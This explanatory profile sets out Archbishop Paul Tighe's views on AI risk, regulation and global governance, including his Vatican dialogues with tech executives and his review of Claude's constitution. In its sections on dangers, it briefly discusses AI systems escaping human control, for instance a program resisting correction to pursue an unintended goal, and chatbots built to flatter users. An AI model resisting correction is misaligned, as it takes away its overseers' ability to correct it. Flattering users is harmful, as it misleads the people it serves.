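# Bishop Paul Tighe's views on AI risk, regulation and international governance

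## Who is Paul Tighe, and how did he come to speak for the Vatican on AI?

Paul Tighe (born 1958) is an Irish Catholic archbishop and a senior official of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has diplomatic relations with states and a voice in international organisations. He is a secretary of its Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department comparable to a government ministry. For about a decade he has also been a main contact between the Vatican and the Silicon Valley companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and he has often spoken in public about the technology's dangers and who should govern it. He came to this role gradually, after a career in law, ethics and media, and through contacts that other people had started.

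### Career and present office

Tighe comes from County Meath and grew up partly in Sligo, where his father worked for IDA Ireland, a state agency that was then starting to seek investment from Silicon Valley. He recalled in a May 2026 Irish Times profile, *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*, that he knew some of the companies' names from home. He took a degree in civil law at University College Dublin, trained for the priesthood in Dublin and Rome, and became a priest in 1983. He then studied moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and lectured in it at two Dublin colleges from 1990.

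Tighe began in law, and he thinks it influenced him. His fullest account of his own thinking is in Green (2022), *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview conducted in December 2021 by Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University in California. Green works with Tighe and his questions are friendly, but the answers are often candid. Tighe describes himself as "not terribly speculative" and inclined to solve problems. He sees ethics as a method that is distinct from positive law and that God does not hand down ready for use, and he believes ethicists must understand an issue before they can speak on it. He advises moral theologians to help decision-makers think ethically rather than act as external experts.

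He then moved into communications, running the press work of the Dublin diocese from 2004. In 2007 Pope Benedict XVI called him to Rome as secretary of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, where he helped set up the pope's Twitter account. According to *The Irish priest behind Vatican’s digital miracle*, he was also secretary to a committee under Lord Patten, a former chairman of the BBC Trust, on reforming the Vatican's media. He told Green that one of the hardest parts of those years was getting colleagues to take the digital world seriously. Many thought of it as less real than the rest of life, which he attributed more to their age than to hostility to technology.

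Those years also taught Tighe to be wary of negative headlines. When his office prepared a statement on the internet, it wanted to avoid "Vatican Condemns Internet", so the staff put the praise first and presented the harm as a failure to realise the internet's potential. Tighe takes the same approach to AI, beginning with something to affirm, such as human dignity, and deriving the prohibition from it. In his view, anyone who affirms human dignity must worry about whatever drives inequality. His hopeful statements about AI are partly a technique, though he also appears to believe them.

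According to *Bishop Paul Desmond Tighe* on Catholic-Hierarchy, a register of Church offices, Pope Francis named Tighe adjunct secretary of the Pontifical Council for Culture in December 2015. He became its secretary in October 2017 and secretary of the present dicastery in June 2022. In Catholic News Agency's *Vatican media guru brings digital perspective to new post*, Tighe spoke of "a strong continuity" between the two fields, since much of his media work had been about how digital culture changes the world.

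Tighe became an archbishop on 21 November 2026, according to GCatholic's *Recent Appointments*, so nearly everything he has said on AI dates from his time as a bishop. InfoVaticana's *León XIV hace arzobispo al vallisoletano García Macías* (2026) adds that Pope Leo XIV conferred the title as a personal one, which means that Tighe holds the rank without governing an archdiocese. Vatican City State called him a bishop in its report on an AI seminar in spring 2026, but *Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican* (Giribaldi and Rogacin, 2026) called him an archbishop on 1 May, months before the promotion. His job did not change with his rank. GCatholic and the Jesuit magazine America (2025) give his post as secretary for culture. This is more exact than the Irish Times's description of him as second in command of the dicastery, because Vatican News reported that Carlo Maria Polvani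 had also become a secretary there.

### How AI reached the Vatican

The industry approached the Vatican first. According to The Irish Times, a group of executives at a 2016 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area asked Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, how they could contact the Vatican. The group, which included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, wanted to warn it of something that was coming. They were interested in religious traditions generally, but the Catholic Church had the practical advantage of a headquarters. Salobir's contacts led to a meeting in a Dominican library in central Rome, which Tighe, who still had a peripheral role in Vatican communications, attended. He was struck by how fast things were moving, which seemed to surprise even the executives.

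That meeting became the first of the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door talks between technology executives and Vatican officials and scholars. They are named after the adjoining church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. In 1633, somewhere in the same complex, the Inquisition made Galileo renounce his view that the earth goes round the sun. Later participants included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Tighe became a go-between, which he attributes mostly to being a native English speaker.

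Tighe described the group's working method to Green. The Silicon Valley side picked articles that people without technical training could follow, and the group discussed them. The Vatican side brought ideas from Thomas Aquinas and the medieval scholastics, which some of its members had to explain to the engineers. Much of the best discussion happened outside the meetings, where people tried out ideas they would not have raised with the full group. This is in effect his case for privacy, and it is a reasonable one. But privacy also means that outsiders must rely on the participants' recollections of what anyone conceded or changed.

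Francis's interest in AI began separately from the Vatican's. Tighe told Green that "the Vatican and Pope Francis are two separate questions". Several European business leaders had gone to the pope with their worries about AI, and in about 2018 Francis called Tighe in, told him about the visit and asked him to develop the contacts and keep in touch. That informal request is the closest thing to a mandate in the story. By 2023 Francis was receiving the participants in the Minerva Dialogues himself and telling them how much he valued the exchange.

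Meanwhile, other Vatican offices had taken up AI on their own. Communications officials encountered it at the Internet Governance Forum and the International Telecommunication Union, two international bodies where the Vatican has a presence. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held high-level conferences, some of them with Stephen Hawking. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life joined with IBM and Microsoft to launch the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles for companies to sign. "The Vatican is not the most coordinated administrative unit", Tighe admitted to Green. He hoped that the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy office, would bring these efforts into one consistent position, though he saw some good in the disorder, since scattered initiatives may reach more places. By his own account, then, the Vatican had no settled position on AI for him to represent in 2021.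 A joint commission of four dicasteries and three papal academies followed only in May 2026, as the US bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*.

### The 2019 conference and the scholars

The private talks had one major public result, a conference at the Vatican in September 2019 called "The Common Good in the Digital Age". The Council for Culture held it with the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Holy See's department for social questions. Hoffman attended, as did Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Tighe credits the earlier closed meetings for their willingness to appear in public. He remembers Hoffman joking that start-ups never lose money by betting on human sin. Green adds in a note that Hoffman revised this in 2021, stressing that impulses towards vice also need active limits.

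As the talks went on, Tighe concluded that a few officials in Rome did not know enough. The expertise was in Catholic universities around the world, and he wanted his office to act as a hub for it. This led to the Council's Centre for Digital Culture and a set of academic groups. By late 2021 the groups had worked together for about two years, entirely online because of the pandemic, and had begun to include people from Asia and Latin America. One of them, the North American AI Research Group, wrote *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the ethics of AI and what it implies for the understanding of human beings. When the network AI and Faith invited Tighe to discuss the book, it presented the book as the work of the dicastery's own research group.

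Santa Clara University was the Californian partner in this effort. Its ethics centre set up the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture with the support of Tighe's Centre for Digital Culture, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Meet the Silicon Valley Priest Helping Vatican Push for Ethical AI*, and published a handbook for companies with it. The institute also supported the research group's book, according to The Good Newsroom's *What Is Anthropic?* The priest in the first title is Brendan McGuire, an Irish former technology executive whose parishioners include AI researchers.

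### The power to convene

Tighe says executives and officials who distrust one another are willing to come to Rome because the Vatican is not trying to become a world power and has no strong commercial interest. "We do not have a horse in the race", he told Green, and so the Church can offer a forum where participants are less suspicious. His example was a one-day seminar that the Council held with the German embassy in October 2021. A neuroscientist, a moral theologian, a philosopher, the head of the European Union's human rights agency and a representative of the engineers' association IEEE spoke to an audience of policymakers. The speakers told him afterwards that they usually met only people like themselves.

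The argument has since become standard in Rome. Currier (2026) reproduces a Vatican News report on a March 2026 seminar at which Tighe spoke. According to the report, the Holy See can promote global governance of AI because it has neither military nor commercial objectives, though this wording is the reporter's summary of the day's themes. Giribaldi and Rogacin likewise report that Tighe credits the Church with "moral authority" and an ability to gather people.

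The claim holds for money and arms, since the Holy See sells no AI models and doesn't compete with anyone who does. Tighe goes further when he says that concern for humanity is the Church's "only real interest". The Church also wants the industry to take its doctrine of the human person seriously, and in the same interview he lists parts of that doctrine, such as the importance of the body, that he says Catholics need to bring to the debate. This is a kind of stake, but the Church is open about it, and it need not stop rivals from meeting.

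It is hard to say whether their meetings have led to anything. When Green pressed him for results, Tighe answered that he was "not sure anything has turned into direct actions", though he could point to mutual respect and, with time, franker criticism on both sides. He was aware that the Vatican often attracts more attention than its events deserve. He also passed on a warning from Christof Koch, the neuroscientist at the October seminar, that people might still be talking about AI after it had already happened.

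### His review of Claude's constitution

Since then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked Tighe for feedback as well as conversation. In January 2026 the company published a long "constitution" that sets out the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have, and it uses this document in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, thank "external reviewers" for contributions and feedback. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counted fifteen names in the list and noticed that two belonged to Catholic clergy, McGuire and Tighe.

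The contact with Anthropic came through Christopher Olah, one of its founders. In Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* (2026), McGuire recalled that the company had asked for the Vatican's direct help to "convene and help the industry" because it was moving so fast. Tighe had already been promoting the Vatican in that role. He gave a more modest account in Taboada Castillo (2026), *Is AI Claude christian?*, saying that Olah wanted feedback from a Catholic perspective, "so we met with him informally". Tighe was struck by Olah's sincerity and by his fear that Claude might do harm.

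Tighe said that Anthropic's people had largely taken a very utilitarian approach, influenced by the effective altruism movement, and had tried to make Claude behave by imposing rules on it, but had then concluded by themselves that rules were not enough. Utilitarianism judges acts by the total good they produce, and Tighe had criticized such theories before he dealt with Anthropic. In 2021 he told Green that scientists drift towards judging by consequences because it seems scientific, and that they then leave out whatever they cannot measure. He made a related point to Taboada Castillo, saying that the developers must listen to different voices to form a full idea of the human good.

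How much he changed the text is unknown. The Observer says he "reviewed" it, while National Catholic Reporter (2026) says he was among several Catholics who "contributed to its drafting". "Reviewed" is the safer description because it agrees with Anthropic's acknowledgements and Tighe's own recollection, and neither he nor the Observer identifies a passage he changed.

His review is not an endorsement either. When the Vatican invited Olah to the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, Ricky Manalo, a priest who writes on AI, cautioned in the National Catholic Reporter against taking the invitation as a church blessing on Anthropic, which had not signed the Rome Call. Olah said the industry needs earnest critics who don't work under its incentives, as everyone inside it does. His reasoning fits Tighe's argument about the Vatican's lack of a stake.

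### What weight his words carry

Catholics do not give equal weight to all Vatican statements, and they give the least to interviews with officials. When Tighe gives an interview, he draws on what he knows from his post and sometimes has his superiors' plans in mind, but he commits nobody else, and no Catholic has to agree with him.

In January 2025, two Vatican departments, or dicasteries, issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. One was Tighe's, and the other is responsible for doctrine. A dicastery's note is an official document issued with the pope's approval, so it has more authority than anything Tighe says about it, though he told Vatican News that it was not the final word on AI (Watkins, 2025, *Bishop Tighe*).

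In a papal message, such as the one for the World Day of Peace each January, the pope himself teaches, usually to urge people to act and seldom to settle a doctrine. A speech to heads of government, like Francis's to the G7 in June 2024, has a similar standing. An encyclical ranks higher. Popes write these formal teaching letters to the whole Church, and often to everyone else, on matters they consider grave. An encyclical's moral principles bind more firmly than its judgements about changing facts, and Leo concedes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

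In December 2021 Tighe thought the Holy See might begin to sketch a future intervention on AI. "I'm not talking encyclicals or anything", he added; "you first have to build yourself up." An encyclical on AI followed four and a half years later, after a message, a speech and a note. The National Catholic Reporter names Tighe as a co-author of the note, but the note states the position of two Vatican departments under a pope, and he may have argued for a different position on any given point.

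## What dangers does he see in AI?

Tighe has described the dangers of AI across interviews and talks between December 2021 and June 2026, without ranking them. He came closest to classifying them in his January 2025 interview with Watkins, where he said that promising inventions become a problem because the system itself has flaws, because people misuse a good tool, or because the tool carries the values of the commercial and political world that produced it. He says the most about that world, and many of the harms he describes stem from who builds AI, who pays for it and whom they are competing with.

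### Concentrated power

Inequality was already one of Tighe's main worries in December 2021. He told Green that people usually mean the wealth of a few against the poverty of many, but that inequality is also "the access to power of the few". He said AI raised the question of "who is going to decide", because far more of the work was being done in commerce than in governments and universities. Using space exploration as an example, he said the rich may prefer to pay for it because engineering problems are easier to deal with than human ones, which he called tragic. He asked who decides where such huge resources go.

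In a public conversation with Alondra Nelson, then a senior science official at the White House, which Commonweal published in October 2022, Tighe explained how money turns into power. He said those who control the technology can lobby, shape the political process, influence where laws get made and shop around for the friendliest jurisdiction. This is a lawyer's account, and a good one, because it shows that inequality is a danger to regulation as well as an injustice, since the people the rules would bind help write them. He is less convincing on why inequality had grown so much in twenty years. He blamed the technology industry's attachment to the "myth of meritocracy", the belief that people deserve whatever they earn. That is a lot for one belief to explain, and in the same answer he also blamed governments for doing nothing.

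By January 2025 he was putting the point more sharply, telling Watkins that digitalisation had given a very small number of people "extraordinary amounts of power", for which they do not necessarily answer to any other institution. In *The financial heavyweight, the media guru and the abuse investigator* (McGarry, 2025), Tighe recalled that the late Pope Francis had the same fear, that AI would serve "the interests only of a powerful elite".

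His most concrete example comes from a presentation on better diagnosis and individual treatment plans that he saw at one of the Minerva Dialogues. He told The Irish Times in May 2026 that it had struck him that without fairer healthcare systems, this would be "great for some" and would make the inequalities more pronounced. The harm in this example is a wider gap between patients who can get the new treatment and those who can't, even though nobody gets worse care than before.

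Tighe also recognises that a cheap diagnostic tool might narrow the gap in places with few doctors. In 2021 he told Green about a student project from a Vatican hackathon that used digital tools to help people in refugee camps communicate their healthcare needs, and he thought AI could add diagnosis to it. His claim is therefore that better medicine widens the gap if access to it stays as unequal as it is now.

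### Weapons and rivalry between states

Tighe gave his widest survey of the dangers on 2 March 2026, at a seminar in Rome on the potential and challenges of AI held by the Vatican's Secretariat for the Economy and the Vatican's labour office. He used the management acronym VUCA (volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity) to describe the world since people took up ChatGPT in 2022. He also explained why he thought the technology was not developing in a neutral space, citing "geopolitical rivalries, commercial pressures, and personal ambitions", according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Vatican hosts seminar on AI and ethics* (2026), a reprint of the English report by Vatican News.

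The longer version by Giribaldi and Rogacin gives more of the reasoning. Tighe argued that without international rules, great powers compete for a technological lead, "especially in the military sphere", and that the suspicion that AI is a financial bubble "encourages risk-taking at the expense of security". He doesn't explain the second link, but a company that expects the money to run out has a reason to release its product before it has finished testing it. The translator may also have chosen "security" over "safety", because Italian and Polish each use a single word for both.

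His example was Anthropic, which had reportedly come under "government pressure to relax its ethical commitments" on military and surveillance uses. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

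Shortly before the seminar, Crux (2026) reported that companies reluctant to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons and espionage were already facing threats of a backlash. The day after the seminar, *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican* (Kosloski, 2026) reported that the United States had been in talks with Anthropic before signing an agreement with OpenAI. A company that holds out on principle can lose the customer to a competitor, which is why Tighe looks to international rules rather than the conscience of individual firms. However, he had recently given Anthropic feedback on its constitution for Claude, so he had a connection to the company he was now presenting as the wronged party.

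Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah (2026) said in a speech at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, *Discorso di Christopher Olah*, that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, faces incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing: the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and the older pressures of pride and ambition. His list is close to the rivalries, pressures and ambitions that Tighe named in March. The two men know each other, so the similarity is weak independent confirmation, but the speech shows that an insider was willing to admit in public what Tighe had alleged. According to Acosta (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial es un arma de doble filo*, Tighe warned in an online discussion at Georgetown University on 2 June that we are in trouble if AI develops as a race for geopolitical or commercial influence.

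He appears to have made no direct public statement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He mentioned war to Watkins as one of the "headline issues", and in a February 2025 episode of the America podcast Inside the Vatican he spent about two minutes on what *Antiqua et Nova* says about work and warfare together. The Vatican (2025) lists him among the note's signatories as secretary for culture. But it was Archbishop Balestrero, the Holy See's observer at the United Nations in Geneva, who presented its position on such weapons there in March 2024, as Vatican News (2024) reported. Tighe's silence is probably due less to a lack of interest than to the fact that the Holy See's diplomats handle arms control.

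### Disinformation and chatbots that flatter

Tighe's view of disinformation comes from his years in Church communications, where he helped to put the pope on Twitter. He included himself when he told Watkins that "many of us" were very quick to embrace social media and did not foresee the polarisation and fake news that would follow.

In 2022 he had traced the problem to how the companies make money. They want to keep users on their platforms, so they show them material they will probably like, and users then meet fewer people who differ from them. He did not put all the blame on the companies, because every user still chooses what to share and hatred is older than the internet, as he knew from the "small but nasty and very ingrained hatreds" of Northern Ireland. But digital media had spread hate speech faster, and anonymity had helped.

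At the March 2026 seminar he extended this argument to chatbots. Their makers, often the same companies that control social media, design them to adapt to the user, to the point of flattery. Giribaldi and Rogacin write that this results in "hallucinations", which they explain as "expected answers, not necessarily accurate".

This conflates sycophancy and hallucination, which engineers treat as separate faults. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, partly because companies train their models on users' approval. A hallucination is a false statement made confidently, such as a reference to a book that does not exist, and it can be unwelcome to the user. The two often occur together, but a company could stop its chatbot from flattering users and still have one that makes things up. Tighe's argument about business models explains the flattery much better than the errors, though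 the reporters may have introduced the confusion.

He had noticed another danger of flattery in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, had warned that dealing with machines that exist almost entirely to do what we want could affect how we deal with people. Tighe told Green that users might come to expect other people to exist for their needs too. If he is right, an obliging chatbot does some harm even when all its answers are correct.

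### Biological weapons and loss of control

The gravest dangers Tighe named come from the same seminar, where he said there are real threats and listed "biological weapons, propaganda, disinformation, systems escaping human control". The quotation is a translation, and only one of the three main accounts of his talk, Giribaldi and Rogacin's, includes the list. The official account, Vatican City State's *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See*, focuses on personal responsibility and good judgement. His exact wording is therefore uncertain, as is whether he spent much of the talk on catastrophe.

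He did not explain how AI would contribute to a biological weapon. Presumably he meant the common worry that a capable model could help someone without much training make a pathogen. That would be an example of someone using a good tool to do harm, which fits his scheme of January 2025.

Tighe has come closest to describing a loss of control in his answer to Watkins, who had brought up Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He said that AI machines will do extraordinary things, that at times we won't be able to understand how, and that they are "developing a capacity to reprogram themselves". Both are part of the problem, since people can hardly correct a system they don't understand, and a system that alters itself may no longer behave as it did when they tested it. But he then asked "where is the responsibility?", which is a moral question about who should answer for what a machine does. People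 who fear a loss of control are asking whether anyone could still stop the machine, and knowing who is responsible would not help with that.

Tighe treats loss of control as a real threat but doesn't explain how it would happen. "Systems escaping human control" could mean a program that resists correction because it is pursuing a goal its makers never intended. It could also mean software that fails in ways nobody foresaw, or governments and companies that gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Tighe doesn't say which he has in mind, though each would need a different response. Laboratory tests might catch a program that resists correction, but they wouldn't stop a ministry from handing over its decisions. He was, however, giving a short talk to a mixed audience that included Vatican staff, and he has never claimed technical expertise.

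### Energy, work and thinking

Tighe thinks people overlook other harms that AI is already causing. He spoke about several on 23 August 2025 at Trinity College Dublin, to a congress of European Catholic theologians. Mac Donald (2025) interviewed him afterwards and reported the talk in *Vatican official warns of AI’s hidden costs to environment, work and society*.

He began with the environment. Noreen Herzfeld, an American professor of theology, had pointed out to him that cloud computing "is not a metaphysical reality". The cloud, he said, is "wires, power, a huge energy consumption", and it also needs water for cooling and raw materials from very vulnerable parts of the world. He therefore warned against "techno optimism", the hope that AI will deal with the environmental crisis for us, because climate change calls for people to consume differently. Four years earlier he had hoped that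 AI would help to model environmental choices, though he said even then that technology was not the only answer. By 2025 he was also considering the resources that AI itself uses. He gave no figures, so his argument doesn't show whether AI saves more energy than it consumes.

He often hears people who expect heavy job losses promise that AI will create enough wealth for everyone to have a share without working, and he called this "a very unilateral way of thinking about work". In Catholic tradition, and outside it, work is also where people find purpose and identity and express their creativity, and for many it is the main place where they learn to live with others. An income from the state or an AI company would not replace any of that. He also said that, for those who keep working, AI and digitalisation are breaking up working relationships, so that people have a task instead of a job and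 must compete with one another to get it.

The argument is strongest against the view that money alone can make up for losing a job. It is weaker as a defence of existing jobs, since many are dull or lonely, and some workers would gladly swap theirs for free time and look for company and purpose elsewhere. Splitting jobs into tasks also began before current AI models, with delivery and taxi apps, and Tighe blames digitalisation as well as AI.

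In March 2026, Tighe discussed the habit of handing thinking to machines, which Vatican City State calls "cognitive off-loading". According to Giribaldi and Rogacin, the danger is greatest for people who cannot judge the results critically or don't know the right questions to ask, and it extends beyond work and study to relationships and the spiritual life. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that everything looks like a nail to someone with a hammer also came up. Tighe's point reveals a trap, because people learn to judge answers by working them out for themselves, so those who delegate early may never acquire the skill they need to delegate safely.

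He also warned institutions that their staff should resist the temptation to put every kind of data into these tools, because this exposes employers to "shadow AI", the use of AI systems that the organisation has not approved and cannot supervise.

### Has his view darkened?

His statements become graver over time. In December 2021 he preferred to start with the benefits, "rather than getting down the track of the particular dangers", and said some people were responding to "a science fiction version of AI". In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, he was happy to "endorse the positive vision" and repeated a friend's advice that anyone who doubted the benefits of science should look at dentistry a hundred years ago. By January 2025 he admitted to "a certain cautionary element" in *Antiqua et Nova*. That August he warned against techno-optimism, and by March 2026 he included biological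 weapons and runaway systems among the dangers.

Much of this change comes from changes in AI rather than in Tighe. He says ChatGPT made the subject urgent by putting the tools in the hands of ordinary people. The occasions also differed. Green asked him about his hopes as well as his fears, while the seminar had "challenges" in its title. He already had concerns in 2021, when he wondered whether AI would end up serving the "immediate needs of a privileged minority" and thought the world was too fractured to agree about AI.

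Tighe's temperament seems to have changed much less than his list of dangers. He is more worried than he was, but he has not become a pessimist. In 2025 he hoped that the Vatican's note took "a middle ground", avoiding both apocalyptic visions and the idea that AI would solve every human problem. In March 2026 he called the threats real but still declined to talk of an apocalypse, and he described AI as something neither to fear nor to idolise. By that summer he usually said that AI magnifies both the best and the worst of humanity.

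He ended his March talk by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that "the future is open and not predetermined". Tighe dismissed as dangerous pseudoscience both determinism, which holds that nothing could turn out otherwise than it does, and historicism, which holds that societies must develop along a fixed course. In 2021 he had told Green that AI might reveal "how determined we are in so many things we do", but he was talking about personal habits and thought that knowing them could make people freer.

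Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict how human knowledge will grow. This is a fair reply both to people who are certain that AI will end in ruin and to people who are certain that progress will take care of itself, but it doesn't help estimate the odds. An unpredictable future could still hold a one in ten chance of disaster, or one in a million, and a government would prepare very differently for each. Tighe has not offered even a rough estimate, or said which of the dangers he describes should be addressed first if there is too little money or political will to deal with them all.

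## What regulation and international governance does he call for?

Tighe has never published a plan for regulating AI, but he has outlined the elements of one in interviews and talks, chiefly his December 2021 conversation with Green and his March 2026 talk in Rome. He wants international rules that get stricter as the risk grows and ban at least the worst uses. He also wants engineers to address ethics while designing a system. He says far less about who should write the rules or how to enforce them.

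### Who is going to decide?

Tighe told Green that because AI affects people everywhere, its ethical questions need a global answer. He has in mind a world of many religions, people with no religion and rival political systems, for which no single tradition can set the rules. International organisations would be the obvious counterweight to the companies that do most of the development. The Holy See has long supported such organisations, but Tighe said the Vatican was concerned that some of them had lost authority, and that loss is the other reason he asks who is going to decide.

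Tighe warned of "creeping, well-intentioned incrementalism", using the example of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which a society clones human beings for their organs. The people in that society wanted to cure diseases, and one step led to another without anyone having set out to kill. Tighe said that somebody had to start a conversation before AI and genetics took us the same way. He asked, "Who can do that?", but did not answer the question before moving on to theology.

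He doesn't want experts to decide alone how AI is governed. He worried about people who will have their lives changed by AI "without having a say", and he admitted that the Church, too, may be inclined to see them as passive recipients of its generosity.

### Rules that follow the risk

The only actual regulatory scheme Tighe discussed with Green was the European Union's, then a proposal. It is risk-based, meaning that uses with greater potential for harm face stricter rules. Tighe called it a "prudential line-drawing exercise" and a "rather simple insight" that helps to set standards.

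The EU's AI Act places more duties on AI systems whose mistakes can do more harm. It adds almost none for a spam filter, because someone can find a misplaced message in the junk folder. A mistake by a program that ranks CVs could deprive an applicant of a job without anyone noticing, and a biased program would repeat the mistake with thousands of people. Euronews (2025) lists CV analysis among the Act's high-risk uses, along with evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The maker of such a program has to assess its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee it.

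The maker does not have to do this yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 until the EU amended the Act, with effect from 27 July that year, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV program and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. But the part of the law that best expresses this idea does not yet apply, five years after Tighe praised it.

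Tighe was right that the EU had chosen a sliding scale based on risk, which is what he liked about the Act. But he slightly misdescribed it when he told Green that the EU was drawing lines by risk instead of attempting a comprehensive regulation. The Act is comprehensive, and covers importers and distributors as well as the companies that make and use AI systems.

He also sees that a simple ranking of risks can hide the flaws in the human decisions AI would replace. He understood why people reject AI decisions about bail or parole, since the software may be biased. But he warned against idealising human judges, and said that the present judicial system might do worse than "even a semi-good AI system". On this view, a regulator has to consider what the AI would replace as well as what harm it could do. This fits strict conditions better than a flat ban, but it makes the regulator's job harder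 because few courts measure how often their decisions are wrong.

### What AI must not do

Tighe expects less from a worldwide agreement than from a European law. He told Green that governments trying to write global statements on AI may have to lower their expectations and "settle for excluding the negative", so it is at least clear what nobody should use AI for.

His model is human rights, which he calls one of humanity's great achievements. People who disagree about almost everything else have agreed on certain "no's", things nobody may do to a human being. Christians and humanists justify these differently, but he thinks their justifications can complement each other. Such an agreement doesn't require China, the United States and the Holy See to share a philosophy.

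Tighe believes people need dialogue to find out what is good for human beings, but that their agreement doesn't make it good. He takes this point from *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, which has a chapter on truth and consensus that Tighe was determined to study further. He would still reject a use of AI that degrades people, even if every government approved it.

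Prohibitions are easiest to write when everyone can recognise the forbidden act. Torture is wrong whatever its purpose, but a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. A treaty could ban the poison without settling who may build or sell the model. Tighe himself regards a list of prohibitions as second best, and says the harder moral task is often to find good ways of using a technology.

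There is a little evidence from Europe for his guess that bans are easier to agree on. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS. But EU member states already share a parliament and a court, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the rest of the world could accept.

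Tighe was doubtful about global cooperation on AI. He spoke to Green a month after COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, which he took as a sign that international cooperation was difficult at the time. He said the global community was "very fractured" and likely to fracture over AI too.

The comparison is partly right. In both cases each country gains if the others hold back, but is tempted not to hold back itself. But almost every country burns fossil fuels, while a handful of companies in two or three countries build the most capable AI models, so an AI agreement would need fewer signatures to have an effect. However, those few may value their lead too much to sign.

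### The programme of March 2026

At the March 2026 seminar, Tighe proposed a response to each of four problems. Giribaldi and Rogacin describe these responses as concrete actions for the Church, so they are not demands on governments, although governments would have to carry out much of the work.

The Church should promote cooperation and global governance of new technologies to counter rivalry between states and companies. It should counter polarisation by renewing what Francis called the culture of encounter, in which people meet and talk with those who differ from them. On inequality, Tighe recalled that a "realistic social pact" must include different cultures and worldviews. The phrase appears to come from the chapter of *Fratelli Tutti* that he had recommended in 2021. The Church should also strengthen its vision of education and its network of universities to stop people from handing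 their thinking over to machines.

The response to inequality is the least convincing of the four. Tighe himself complains that a few people hold the money and the power, but a pact that respects every culture could leave both with them. Education is the most practical response, since the Church already runs schools and universities and can change what they teach without anyone's permission.

The reporters also name representativeness, transparency and intelligibility as the key words against the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's term for treating every problem as one of technical control and efficiency. Representativeness concerns who takes part in the decisions, transparency concerns what companies must disclose, and intelligibility concerns whether people can understand how a system reached its result. A lawyer could draft rules from these terms, but the report does not develop them that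 far.

Tighe has put some of the programme into practice. In April 2026 he gave the keynote conversation at a symposium in Rome on Chinese and Western views of AI, which his dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture helped organise, according to Georgetown University's *The Human Impact of the AI Revolution*. He had attended a similar meeting in California in 2019. These events bring together people from the countries whose rivalry worries him most, but the participants are mainly scholars, who cannot make commitments for their governments.

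At a Vatican conference in May, he went on to call for a wider coalition. He wanted "an alliance between various constituencies" because AI affects every part of life, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Think, collaborate, learn* (2026), a reprint of a Vatican News report. He said engineers, entrepreneurs and the public share responsibility, which for users includes deciding "when to AI and when not to AI". His main lesson from the day was that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. This matters to his case for regulation because people would not try to regulate something they thought they could not change.

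### Ethics in the workshop

Laws arrive late, and Tighe puts at least as much hope in what happens before they pass. Because he sees ethics as a method, he wants it to be part of the technical work. He told Green that AI will not accidentally become ethical by design.

He suggested that people from different disciplines start with a project everyone agrees is good, perhaps on ecology or migration. The project would be worth doing in itself, and working on it together would help a programmer, a lawyer and a philosopher learn to understand one another before they reached a question that divided them.

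This won't help much if the company loses money by listening. Tighe observed that the most profitable parts of the internet have not necessarily been its noblest, and he hoped that the valuable uses of AI would also be the profitable ones. He didn't explain how to bring this about. The users of a health tool for refugee camps, for instance, cannot pay for it, so a government or an aid agency would have to buy it. Laws could make harmful products less profitable by imposing fines and liability for damage. His ethics of design therefore depends on regulation more than he acknowledges.

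### What he leaves open

Tighe told Green that the Holy See should bring its insights to the UN and UNESCO, but he has not said which body should govern AI, or whether the world needs a new one. His superiors have not settled this either. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify the international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

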